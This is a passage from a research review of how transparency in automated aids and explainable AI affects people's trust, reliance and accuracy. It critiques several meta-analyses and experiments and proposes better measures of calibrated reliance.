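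*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 164 comparisons from 30 studies and found an average effect on trust of 0.48, using a version of *d* that corrects for small samples. Features of the automation had an average effect of 0.53, and characteristics of the person 0.49. These averages cover many influences on trust, so they don't show how much transparency contributes.

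Sargent and colleagues did isolate transparency. Short quotes their effects on trust as 0.72 in routine tasks and 1.12 after a failure, both well above the 2016 benchmark. In routine tasks, trust rose much more than dependence. But none of these results shows whether people trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones.

Second-hand accounts of this meta-analysis also differ. Pharmer and colleagues describe the accuracy benefit it found as large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

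*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is the main synthesis for machine-learning systems. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 and selected 90 of the 1,305 they found. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. If both follow bell curves, someone who scores above average on explainability has about a 56 percent chance of scoring above average on trust, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

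The abstract calls this correlation moderate, but the results section calls it weak. Weak is the better description because the paper's scale puts moderate correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

The correlation also varied considerably between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 percent of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance, and that the variance of the true effects, *T*², is 0.009. These figures give a 95 percent prediction interval of about 0.01 to 0.37 for the correlation in a new study, which should therefore be positive but could be negligible or fairly strong.

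### Weaknesses in the 90 studies

Explainability and trust can be correlated even if explanations don't raise trust. In a typical survey, people rate how well they understand a system and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system may rate both highly, and someone who already trusts it may assume that its workings make sense. Only an experiment that gives explanations to some people but not others can distinguish these possibilities from a real effect.

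Atf and Lewis don't report separate averages for surveys and experiments. In their selection criteria, they mention correlation coefficients and composite reliability, a statistic for questionnaires with several items, which suggests that surveys make up a good part of the evidence. They still conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

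The paper also doesn't explain how 30 of the 90 studies contributed to the average. These studies reportedly measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and interviews don't normally produce a correlation. Some may also have collected numbers, since the selection criteria excluded qualitative and mixed studies without statistics.

The published figures imply that the average includes at least 67 results, more than the 60 questionnaire studies would provide if each contributed one. Each result's weight is 1/(*v* + *T*²), so none can weigh more than 1/0.009, or about 111, and the standard error implies a total weight of about 7,400. Either some questionnaire studies contributed several correlations, or some of the qualitative studies also contributed correlations.

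The search may also have missed disappointing results, because it required the words "explainability" and "trust" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. Researchers who measured trust as a side issue and found no change might well leave it out of the abstract. Atf and Lewis saw little sign of publication bias in a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. But the plot can look symmetrical even when the search has missed studies of every size.

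Finally, the analysis combines two kinds of trust that its authors consider ethically different. "Trust enforcement" means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, while "trust empowerment" means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide whether to trust it. An average that counts every increase in trust as a benefit can't show whether explanations inform people or merely persuade them.

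Trust can also depend on things other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool showing their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool worked, but they trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

### Trusting more and depending more

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both and found that the correlation across people was low on average. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it was not statistically significant. People who said they trusted the automation more did not reliably depend on it more, although many researchers treat trust as a guide to what people will do.

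People may follow a system they distrust because they are busy or can't do the task themselves. They may also check a system they trust because a mistake would be serious. Answers to a few questions are a noisy record of someone's attitude, which further weakens the link between measured trust and behaviour. If nearly everyone follows the advice most of the time, there is little variation in behaviour for trust to predict.

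In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised dependence. On this pattern, an improvement that raised trust by 0.6 standard deviations would raise dependence by about 0.3. Anyone who predicts behaviour from trust ratings will therefore tend to overestimate the change.

In their own ship-steering experiments, Pharmer and colleagues found correlations of 0.45, 0.59 and 0.67 between trust and compliance, well above the average in the review. They measured trust at the end of the session, in a questionnaire that also asked people whether they had followed the advice. Some participants may have inferred their trust from what they remembered doing, so the correlations don't show that trust led to compliance.

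The second of those experiments also shows why lower trust isn't always bad. Participants who saw the aid's confidence in its advice rated their trust at 7.24 out of 10, compared with 8.10 for those who didn't. The difference was not significant, but lower trust could have been appropriate, because a quarter of the aid's recommendations to turn were wrong.

The confidence ratings themselves were poorly calibrated:

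| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence the aid displayed | Turn advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

The ratings correctly indicated which problems were harder, but they understated the aid's accuracy on easy problems and overstated it on hard ones. Someone who took the percentages literally would therefore have trusted the aid too little or too much. Designers who display confidence ratings need to check that they match the system's record.

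Trust may also affect how closely people watch a system, which matters more than compliance when the system acts without human approval. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* was prompted by earlier observations that people who trust automation more may look at it less. If so, a display that raises trust could make people less likely to notice a failure, even if it helps them understand the failures they do notice.

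### Finding the hostile ship

An experiment with a simulated radar screen shows that people's behaviour does not always match their trust in automation. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 online participants steered a ship among six others. One of the six was hostile, and was either hunting the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowing it by copying its movements. Participants had 35 moves to identify the hostile ship and whether it was hunting or shadowing. About a quarter of each ship's moves were random, so participants had to watch for a pattern and remember it.

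Without help, participants were right about half the time. An automated aid then highlighted the most likely suspect from the sixth move on and updated its choice after every move. The aid was right 87 percent of the time on average, and it raised participants' accuracy to 75 percent.

Half of the participants also saw a written reason for the highlighting, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the aid on a single question, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

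| | Without the reason | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| All advice followed | 86% | 88% |
| Wrong advice followed | 68% | 74% |

The explanation raised trust (*d* = 0.37), but neither difference in compliance was statistically significant. Accuracy didn't change significantly either. Participants paused for longer when the message first appeared, so they seem to have read it.

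Patton and colleagues' conclusion that transparency "did not impact compliance at all" is too strong. Each person had only 16 trials with the aid, so a typical participant saw about two wrong recommendations. Based on the published test statistic, the explanation could have lowered the rate at which people followed wrong advice by as much as 8 points or raised it by as much as 20. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of better calibration, but it doesn't rule out a substantial increase in misplaced dependence.

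The effect on overall compliance was 0.18, about half the effect on trust. Patton and Wickens found a similar two-to-one ratio when reliability changed, although this may be a coincidence. Detecting an effect of 0.18 reliably would take nearly 500 people per group, about eight times as many as the experiment had.

Overall compliance was also a poor guide to calibration. Across both groups, people followed 87 percent of the aid's advice, which matched its reliability. But they followed 71 percent of its wrong advice, which implies that they followed only about 89 percent of its right advice. They relied on the aid the right amount on average but were not very good at telling when to follow it.

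The message may have failed to help because participants could already see what it described. Once they had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93 percent of the time, with or without the message. Patton and colleagues also suggest that remembering the ships' movements left participants with little capacity to use the message.

The content of the message may be another reason. The aid could wrongly suspect a harmless ship that happened to move in the same direction as the participant. Telling the participant that this ship had matched most of their moves would be accurate, but it would make the wrong suspect look more convincing. A better message might compare the leading suspect with the runner-up, so that people could see when the evidence was close.

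### Telling people to check

If transparency lets people find errors but they don't look for them, a prompt might help. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, tested this with the group's usual task of managing uncrewed vehicles. All participants used both low- and high-transparency displays. When their trust was inappropriate, half also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

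High transparency made people more accurate and faster, lowered their perceived workload, and raised their trust. The feedback didn't improve accuracy, either by itself or by increasing the benefit of transparency.

Trust and accuracy both rose, which is a good sign, but accuracy may have improved mostly because people accepted correct advice more often, as in the group's earlier experiments.

A general instruction to be careful also leaves people to work out what is wrong. More specific prompts have had better results. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, describes a pothole-detection experiment by Okamura and Yamada. A cue appeared when people ignored the system while its accuracy was high, or followed it while its accuracy was low. People who saw these cues performed better than those who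 saw continuous information about the system's performance.

That approach works only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A cue based on the system's own confidence would give no warning of an error made with high confidence, such as one caused by a faulty sensor.

### What studies of calibration have found

Wischnewski and colleagues included only studies that compared trust with what the system could do. They excluded experiments that merely measured trust with and without an explanation, because those experiments can't show whether an increase was appropriate. By that standard, the correlation in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis provides almost no information about calibration.

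Even without help, people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. But some studies found that they adjust their trust too little, so they trust poor systems too much and good ones too little. In one experiment, people reacted more strongly to a fall in reliability than to a rise. They rated a system that had dropped from perfect to 80 percent reliability below one that had been at 80 percent throughout.

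Information about uncertainty, confidence and changing reliability improved trust calibration in several experiments, though it sometimes increased workload. Explanations helped in some experiments and made no difference in others. In one experiment, they helped only when the system was unreliable, perhaps because users of a highly reliable system have little to correct.

Only two of the 96 studies were medical. Wischnewski and colleagues rejected several health papers because the papers aimed to increase trust regardless of how well the system worked. That is a strange goal for a diagnostic aid, since doctors will probably make more mistakes if they put more trust in a poor aid.

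The survey did not calculate an average effect, and the studies would have been hard to combine because they measured calibration in three ways. Most compared trust in more and less reliable systems, which shows whether people can tell the systems apart but not whether they trust either too much. Others measured how closely trust follows reliability, but people whose trust rises and falls with reliability may still overreact. A further 18 papers compared people's behaviour with the ideal for the task. This is usually the most useful measure for a designer, although people may also depend on a system to save effort.

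### What a meta-analysis of calibration would have to measure

A meta-analysis of calibration would need data on each system's reliability and on whether transparency changed trust differently for reliable and unreliable systems. The invented ratings below show why an average change in trust is not enough.

| Display | Trust in a system that is right 90% of the time | Trust in a system that is right 60% of the time | Average |
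|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Transparent display A | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Transparent display B | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.65 |

Display A raises trust in both systems equally, so people are no better at telling them apart. Display B widens the gap in trust between the systems from 0.4 to 1.5 points, which is much closer to what Chen and colleagues wanted from transparency. An ordinary meta-analysis of trust would nevertheless count A as a success and B as a slight failure.

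The gap still doesn't show whether trust is at the right level, because a seven-point rating has no correct value. Participants in the hostile-ship experiment weren't using the scale to estimate how often the aid was right, so any comparison between their ratings and its 87 percent reliability is arbitrary. If 1 had meant never right and 7 always right, the explanation would have raised trust from the equivalent of 67 percent reliability to 75 percent, which would be an improvement. Researchers could avoid this problem by also asking people how often they expect the system to be right, ideally with separate estimates for easy and hard cases.

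Studies of behaviour should at least report how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate dependence on AI advice and found no consensus on how to do it. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, and eight measured how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure alone distinguishes accepting good advice from rejecting bad advice.

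For two newer measures, people must answer before they see the advice. The first is how often someone who was initially wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, and the second is how often someone who was initially right resists the AI's wrong answer. A person who switches in 30 of 40 cases of the first kind and resists in 4 of 10 of the second scores 75 and 40 percent, which suggests that they learn from good advice but give way too easily to bad advice.

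These measures leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at the start. A transparent display might be especially valuable there, because it could reveal a mistake that would otherwise be missed. The measures also require people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation, which may change how they treat it. In practice, operators often see the recommendation before forming their own view. The two simpler acceptance rates cover every case and don't require a first answer.

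A convincing test would also need a lot of data. Researchers would have to compare transparency's effect on trust in reliable systems with its effect on trust in unreliable ones. If each person sees only one display and one system, detecting a difference between those effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large change in average trust. Each participant must also see enough wrong advice to give a stable estimate of how often they accept it.

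Some of the evidence may already exist. Computerised experiments usually record which advice was right and what each participant did, so researchers could use data from past studies to publish separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

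## When do the benefits shrink or disappear?

Transparency reduces errors less after automation fails than while it works. The main meta-analysis is not known to give separate averages for any other condition. Single experiments suggest that the benefit also depends on what a display shows, how much it shows, and whether it can reveal the automation's mistakes. Most of these experiments tested only one display on one task, so they give reason to doubt that transparency always helps but are weaker evidence of when it doesn't.

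### Pooled comparisons

A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect. To test one, meta-analysts sort studies into groups and compare their average effects. Sargent and colleagues did this for routine tasks and failures.

Short also quotes their overall effects, 0.81 for trust and 0.45 for dependence. If these are weighted averages of the routine and failure results, the failure experiments supplied about a fifth of the weight for trust and a third for dependence, but only a twentieth for errors, the outcome that matters most.

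The comparison is also between different studies, and the experiments on failures may use harder tasks, other displays or more experienced participants. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. A better test gives the same people the same display before and after a failure, as the air traffic control study did.

Neither Short nor Pharmer and colleagues give separate averages for raw data, confidence ratings or other forms of transparency, so evidence on each form has to come from individual experiments.

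### Explaining the rules beforehand

An explanation given before a task takes no reading time during it. In the first ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the instructions explained the aid in advance. The rules of navigation favour turning right and passing behind the other ship, but the aid sometimes recommended a left turn because it was better overall. Participants in the earlier study used for comparison had often refused that advice. Participants who knew that the aid had weighed the rules had more reason to accept it.

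Pharmer and colleagues report that compliance rose mainly for left turns, but they give two sets of figures for the earlier study.

| Advice followed | Earlier study, as given in the introduction | Earlier study, as given in the results and discussion | New experiment, correct advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns | 63% | 48% | 61% |
| Right turns | 89% | – | 82% |
| Overall | 71% | 66% | 72% |

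The explanation was associated with a clear improvement if we use the lower figures, but with no rise in compliance with left turns if we use the higher ones. The two sets may count different trials, but Pharmer and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The result for safety is no clearer. After the first experiment, the paper concludes that ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study, but its general discussion describes the distances as equivalent. Participants followed 68 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 85 percent before, but they followed 72 percent of the correct turn advice, so they were barely better than chance at telling correct advice from wrong.

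The algorithm changed along with the instructions, so a better test would be to give everyone the same aid and explain it to a randomly chosen half. This is worth testing because a simple rule is easy to remember and explaining it takes almost no effort.

### Reasons, uncertainty and confidence ratings

Displays that give reasons for each recommendation have worked better in studies. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles and chose between two plans, one of which an automated agent recommended. The basic display showed only the plan. A second version added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed, and a third added what the agent was unsure about.

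| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The top row comes from subtracting the reported gains from the figures below it. Reasons helped people with both right and wrong advice. The uncertainty information added little for right advice but helped people reject 14 percentage points more of the wrong advice. They accepted no less of the right advice, so they weren't simply becoming more suspicious.

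The uncertainty messages worked much better than showing the aid's calculations, which hardly affected how often people caught errors in the study by Loft's group. The messages may have worked better because they named the weak point in a plan, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed," so people knew what to check.

A percentage alone gives no such lead. In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, which had 56 participants, those who saw the aid's confidence accepted 76 percent of its right advice, compared with 75 percent for those who didn't, and 61 percent of its wrong advice, compared with 51 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

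With about 28 people per group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect (*d* = 0.75) but a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Both groups had also received the explanation of the rules beforehand, so the experiment tested what confidence ratings add to an aid that people already partly understand. The ratings may add more to an opaque aid.

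The ratings may have been of little use for other reasons too. They never fell below 65 percent, so even the lowest rating meant that the advice was more likely right than wrong. Participants also seem to have noticed the difficult cases without the ratings. Across both groups, they followed 81 percent of the advice on easy problems, 73 percent on medium ones and 64 percent on hard ones. Confidence ratings had no overall benefit in the vehicle-management experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues either.

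The most encouraging result for raw data is still the side view of air traffic, which helped controllers cope with an aid's first bad recommendation. None of these experiments compared all four forms on the same task, so they can't provide a ranking. But they suggest that information people can check against the situation is more useful than a general measure of confidence.

### When more information is worse

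Bhaskara reviewed five studies that compared three or four levels of transparency. Displaying reasons generally improved performance, but the most detailed display was not always the best. She suggested that too much information may overwhelm operators.

In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and how long ago the report of it had arrived. The second group accepted wrong advice significantly less often than the first, but adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit.

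The extra information was only a few words, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Wright and colleagues observed that the information seemed to create ambiguity. For example, a participant can't tell whether an hour-old report of fog is still accurate. The information may have been hard to interpret, which would call for a clearer display rather than a shorter one.

In a second study by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers with a robot. They used the least fuel when the display gave reasons. They used more when it also predicted each route's effect on resources, but still less than people with the basic display. Battery use did not differ significantly between the displays, and an earlier experiment without the robot found no difference in resource use.

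The remaining evidence for an upper limit is weaker. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, people monitoring a robotic squad member understood it best when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores did not differ significantly from those at any other level of transparency, including the best, so the study doesn't show that showing uncertainty did any harm.

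Some results of this kind will occur by chance. If three displays were equally good, the most detailed one would score best only about a third of the time. The three studies that measured workload with a standard questionnaire found no increase, which counts against overload as a general explanation. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the fullest display was clearly the best for rejecting wrong advice, which shows that there is no fixed amount of detail at which designers should stop.

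Graphics might let people take in more information without slowing down, as Gegoff and colleagues suspected. The studies in Bhaskara's review can't confirm this because they varied how much the display showed, not whether it used words or pictures. For instance, Mercado and colleagues gave the agent's reasons in both a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram, so any benefit could have come from either one.

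### Time pressure

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether time pressure removes the benefits of transparency, since people need time to use a transparent display. In their usual vehicle task, they gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept the aid's advice. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised perceived workload. High transparency improved accuracy, trust and perceived usability, but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

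Transparency could still have helped people under time pressure. Suppose that hurrying lowers accuracy from 80 to 74 percent with a basic display, and from 86 to 80 percent with a transparent one. The transparent display raises accuracy by 6 points whether or not people hurry, but it doesn't reduce the 6 points they lose by hurrying. In this case, a designer should still add the transparent display, but shouldn't use it as a reason to give people less time.

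Twelve seconds is also longer than some emergencies allow. In the study by van de Merwe and colleagues, a display of the system's reasoning slowed navigators even without a strict time limit.

But transparency can save time when people would otherwise stop to check. In the experiment where participants could pay for a calculator, Loft and colleagues found that higher stakes slowed decisions, but greater transparency eliminated the delay.

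Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' idea of showing hurried operators only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Tatasciore and Loft's experiment shows that time pressure matters, but it didn't test which information to leave out.

### Components and procedures in a nuclear control room

The kind of automation may also matter. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson tested two kinds in their nuclear simulator. In the first two experiments, they made the automation of individual components more transparent, including controllers, which keep a quantity such as a water level steady, and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe.

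Crews responded faster in one of the first two experiments and rated their own awareness higher in the other. Neither benefit reappeared in the third experiment, where automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, but that designers should be cautious about extending it to automation that acts as an agent. Their warning is reasonable, especially because the participants were professionals in a realistic control room. Rajabiyazdi's reading, that more information went with worse performance as automation became more capable, is a stronger claim because it requires evidence of harm, not just the absence of a benefit.

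It is also unclear what caused the difference, because both the automation and the way crews received information about it changed between the experiments. Component automation may leave more to explain. When a pump doesn't start, the operator needs to know which interlock is blocking it, and a message can show this immediately. But an experienced crew may already know what each step of a procedure is for, so displaying the steps would help them less.

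Despite this result, transparency can help with some agents. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent recommended whole plans, and showing its reasons clearly helped. But participants had to approve each plan, while the procedure automation took control itself. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, gains in situation awareness were also less consistent when people only monitored an automated system than when they had to step in.

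### Errors that raw data can and cannot reveal

Short tested both kinds of forecasting error described earlier, those that raw data can reveal and those that they can't. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 students, each student advised a school that was to close if at least 6 inches of snow fell. Each made 20 decisions with forecasts that were right either 70 or 90 percent of the time.

For half the decisions, students also saw the information behind the forecast. Icons showed whether temperature, humidity and air pressure favoured heavy snow, and a map showed the storm, the school and the wind direction. In the first experiment, this information always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, it matched the actual snowfall, so a careful student could spot a bad forecast.

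| Effect of showing raw data | First experiment: data match the forecast | Second experiment: data match the snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust during the task | Higher | Higher |
| Trust at the end | No clear change | Higher, mainly for the less reliable forecasts |
| Forecasts followed | No clear change | Fewer |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No clear change |

The first experiment is one of the few in which transparency significantly reduced accuracy. If students got 70 percent of their decisions right without the raw data, the published effect implies they would get about 62 percent right with it. Their trust in the forecasts still grew as the experiment went on.

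Part of this drop may come from the forecasts themselves, because each display had its own fixed set. Students tended to doubt forecasts of exactly 6 inches. Among the more reliable forecasts, the display without raw data had only one error, a 6-inch forecast that many students would have doubted anyway. The only error in the display with raw data was a 4-inch forecast, which they were more likely to believe. Future experiments could avoid this by swapping the sets between displays.

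The second experiment seems to have used the same sets, so the sets can't easily explain why accuracy fell only in the first. Short's comparison of accuracy between the experiments was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Comparing the two published effects of transparency directly gives a clearer difference, about three times its standard error. This supports the idea that raw data are more useful when they can expose a mistake, although Short did not randomly assign students to the two experiments.

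Even then, the benefit was small. Suppose that without raw data, students using the less reliable forecasts followed 85 percent of them and made the correct decision 70 percent of the time. The published effects imply that with raw data they would follow about 77 percent and decide correctly about 72 percent of the time. Out of 100 forecasts, they would reject about 5 more wrong ones, but also about 3 more right ones.

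The icons were probably part of the problem. Several students found them confusing, and Short did not tell them how many inches of snow a given number of icons pointing to heavy snow represented. Still, 78 and 84 percent in the two experiments preferred forecasts with raw data, and more than half thought those forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds were equally reliable. A designer who relied on users' opinions would have chosen the raw data even in the first experiment, where it was associated with worse decisions.

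### The reliability of the automation

In Short's second experiment, raw data raised final trust mainly when the forecasts were less reliable. Previous experiments that varied both reliability and transparency had mixed results. Short describes two, by Hussein and colleagues and by Wright and colleagues, in which the effect of transparency did not depend on reliability. Transparency widened the gap in trust between more and less reliable systems in a third experiment, by Kaltenbach and Dolgov, but narrowed it in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues.

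When a display narrows the gap in trust between a reliable and an unreliable system, people may follow the unreliable one when they shouldn't. The narrower gap could still be appropriate if the display also helps them use the unreliable system well, and participants in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues did recognise more of that system's good advice.

Short concludes that when automation is highly reliable, transparency only complicates decisions and designers can leave it out. Her experiments can't support such a general recommendation. Students using the more reliable forecasts saw only one wrong forecast with each display, so she had almost no chance to measure whether raw data helped them catch rare errors, which is the benefit that matters most for highly reliable systems.

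### Conditions and strength of evidence

| Condition | Effect on the benefit of transparency | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation has failed | Smaller reduction in errors, larger increases in trust and dependence | Moderate: pooled comparison between studies, but few failure results for errors |
| Explanation of the rules before use | Possibly more compliance; effect on safety unclear | Very weak: comparison of separate experiments with different algorithms |
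| Reasons for each recommendation | Often better performance | Moderate: several single experiments, with exceptions |
| Uncertainty that names its cause | More wrong advice rejected | Weak: one experiment with a large effect |
| Confidence shown only as a rating | No overall benefit | Moderate: two controlled experiments, one of them small |
| The most detailed display | Sometimes best, sometimes worse than the level below | Weak: single experiments that disagree |
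| Text or graphics | Unknown | No direct comparison in the studies reviewed |
| Less time to decide | Transparency still helps, but does not offset the harm from hurrying | Weak: one experiment |
| Automation of procedures instead of components | Benefits did not reappear | Weak to moderate: three experiments with professionals, but the displays changed too |
| Raw data that agree with a wrong forecast | Lower accuracy | Weak: one experiment with unequal sets of forecasts |
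| Raw data that can reveal a wrong forecast | Less dependence, no clear gain in accuracy | Weak: one experiment with the same problem |
| More reliable automation | Mixed effects on trust; little evidence about rare errors | Weak: single experiments that disagree |
| People only monitor | Less consistent gains in situation awareness | Weak: a count of significant results in a few studies |

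## Do the findings hold for explanations from machine-learning systems?

Adding explanations to a machine-learning system's advice makes people only slightly more accurate on average. In most of the experiments behind this finding, people classify one case after another, so the results provide little evidence about people who have fallen out of the loop. A language-model agent carries out a long task by itself and returns the result, so supervising one is closer to the captain's job on Flight 006. The few experiments on such agents are small, but participants often missed errors even when they could see the agent's steps or its code.

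### Explanations of a learned model

Most of the displays in earlier sections show quantities that engineers defined, such as an aircraft's altitude or a vehicle's travel time. A machine-learning model learns from examples and may contain millions of adjustable numbers that mean nothing to its users. Researchers therefore often use a separate method to explain a prediction after the model has made it. Three types of explanation are common. The examples here use an invented model that predicts an applicant will not repay a loan.

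| Type | What it tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs influenced the prediction | High debt counted heavily against the applicant, and a steady job counted slightly in favour |
| Counterfactual | What change would reverse the prediction | With €3,000 less debt, the model would predict repayment |
| Example-based | Which similar cases had the same outcome | Three past applicants with similar debts and income did not repay |

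LIME, a popular method for producing feature attributions, alters the case slightly many times, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights it shows belong to this formula, which only approximates the model. For example, a model might predict default only when an applicant has both high debt and a new job. The formula would give each factor its own weight, although in the model neither matters without the other.

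An explanation can therefore misdescribe the model even when all the data are correct. But if the learned model is a small set of decision rules, the system can show the user exactly the rules it applies.

Feature attributions also tend to add few facts about the case itself, unlike the side view of air traffic, which showed controllers something that was hard to see on their radar. A loan officer can already see the applicant's debts, and the attribution adds only how heavily the model weighed them. The officer has to know how heavily the debts should count to catch a mistake.

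### Two comparisons, two very different effects

Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg pooled experiments on these three types in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). He searched three databases, followed up citations, and selected 27 articles containing 33 studies, all of which measured how often people made the right choice in a classification task. He left out experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect their performance with the next.

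Haag compared AI advice that came with explanations to the same kind of advice without them, and to no support. He used the version of *d* that corrects for small samples.

| | Explained AI compared with no support | Explained AI compared with unexplained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Average effect on accuracy | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
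| Share of variation beyond chance | 86% | 50% |

Only a comparison between AI advice with and without explanations isolates the effect of transparency. Suppose people get 65 percent of cases right alone, 75 percent with AI advice, and 76 percent when the advice comes with an explanation, with a standard deviation of 10 points throughout. Explained AI then improves on no support by 1.1 standard deviations, but the explanation adds only 0.1 of that. A company that tested its explained system only against unaided staff would see a large improvement and might wrongly credit the explanations.

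An effect of 0.09 is tiny, about one more correct decision in every hundred with that standard deviation of 10 points. An experiment with separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so it is no surprise that single experiments disagree.

Their results also differ because the true effect varies. The published figures imply a prediction interval of very roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so an explanation in a new system could do moderate good or some harm. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average hardly changed (0.10), but the share of variation beyond chance fell from 50 to 15 percent. He takes this to mean that a few unusual settings cause most of the variation. That may be right, but removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

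Sargent and colleagues found an effect on errors about eleven times as large as Haag's estimate, probably in part because they defined transparency more broadly. They included raw data, which can give people new facts about the situation, and confidence ratings. Some of the "unexplained" AI in Haag's analysis already displayed confidence ratings, which could have lowered his estimate slightly.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine articles. According to Haag, it found a similarly small benefit from adding explanations to AI advice, but the result was not statistically significant. The two analyses share some studies, and Haag took some of his data from the earlier one, so their agreement is only partly independent.

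### Study quality and type of explanation

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The most common problem was that researchers did not explain how they had assigned people to groups or check that the groups were similar at the start.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice | 95% confidence interval |
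|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The differences between these groups were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval just included zero. The paper reports the middle result as significant (*p* = 0.02), which contradicts the interval in the table.

Weak methods may have exaggerated the benefit, but the four studies at high risk of bias could easily share something else that explains it, such as an easier task. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies had larger effects, although that difference could be due to chance. The best estimate for a well-run study is still close to zero.

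The type of explanation made no clear difference (*p* = 0.49). The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples (interval −0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (interval −0.26 to 0.21). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so there could still be useful differences between the types.

Haag suggests that how well an explanation matches the task matters more than the type of explanation. His analysis didn't test this, but some individual studies fit it. Examples helped people most when they were judging whether mushrooms were edible, while showing how much each input mattered worked best for predicting forest cover and whether offenders would commit another crime.

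### Factory workers and radiologists

Haag's 27 articles don't include one of the most favourable results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested professionals on realistic work. Workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the AI's score for each picture, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that colours the parts of a picture that influenced the score.

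| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over healthy and faulty cases | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the effects on accuracy were roughly 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, far above Haag's average. The heatmaps did not slow either group down.

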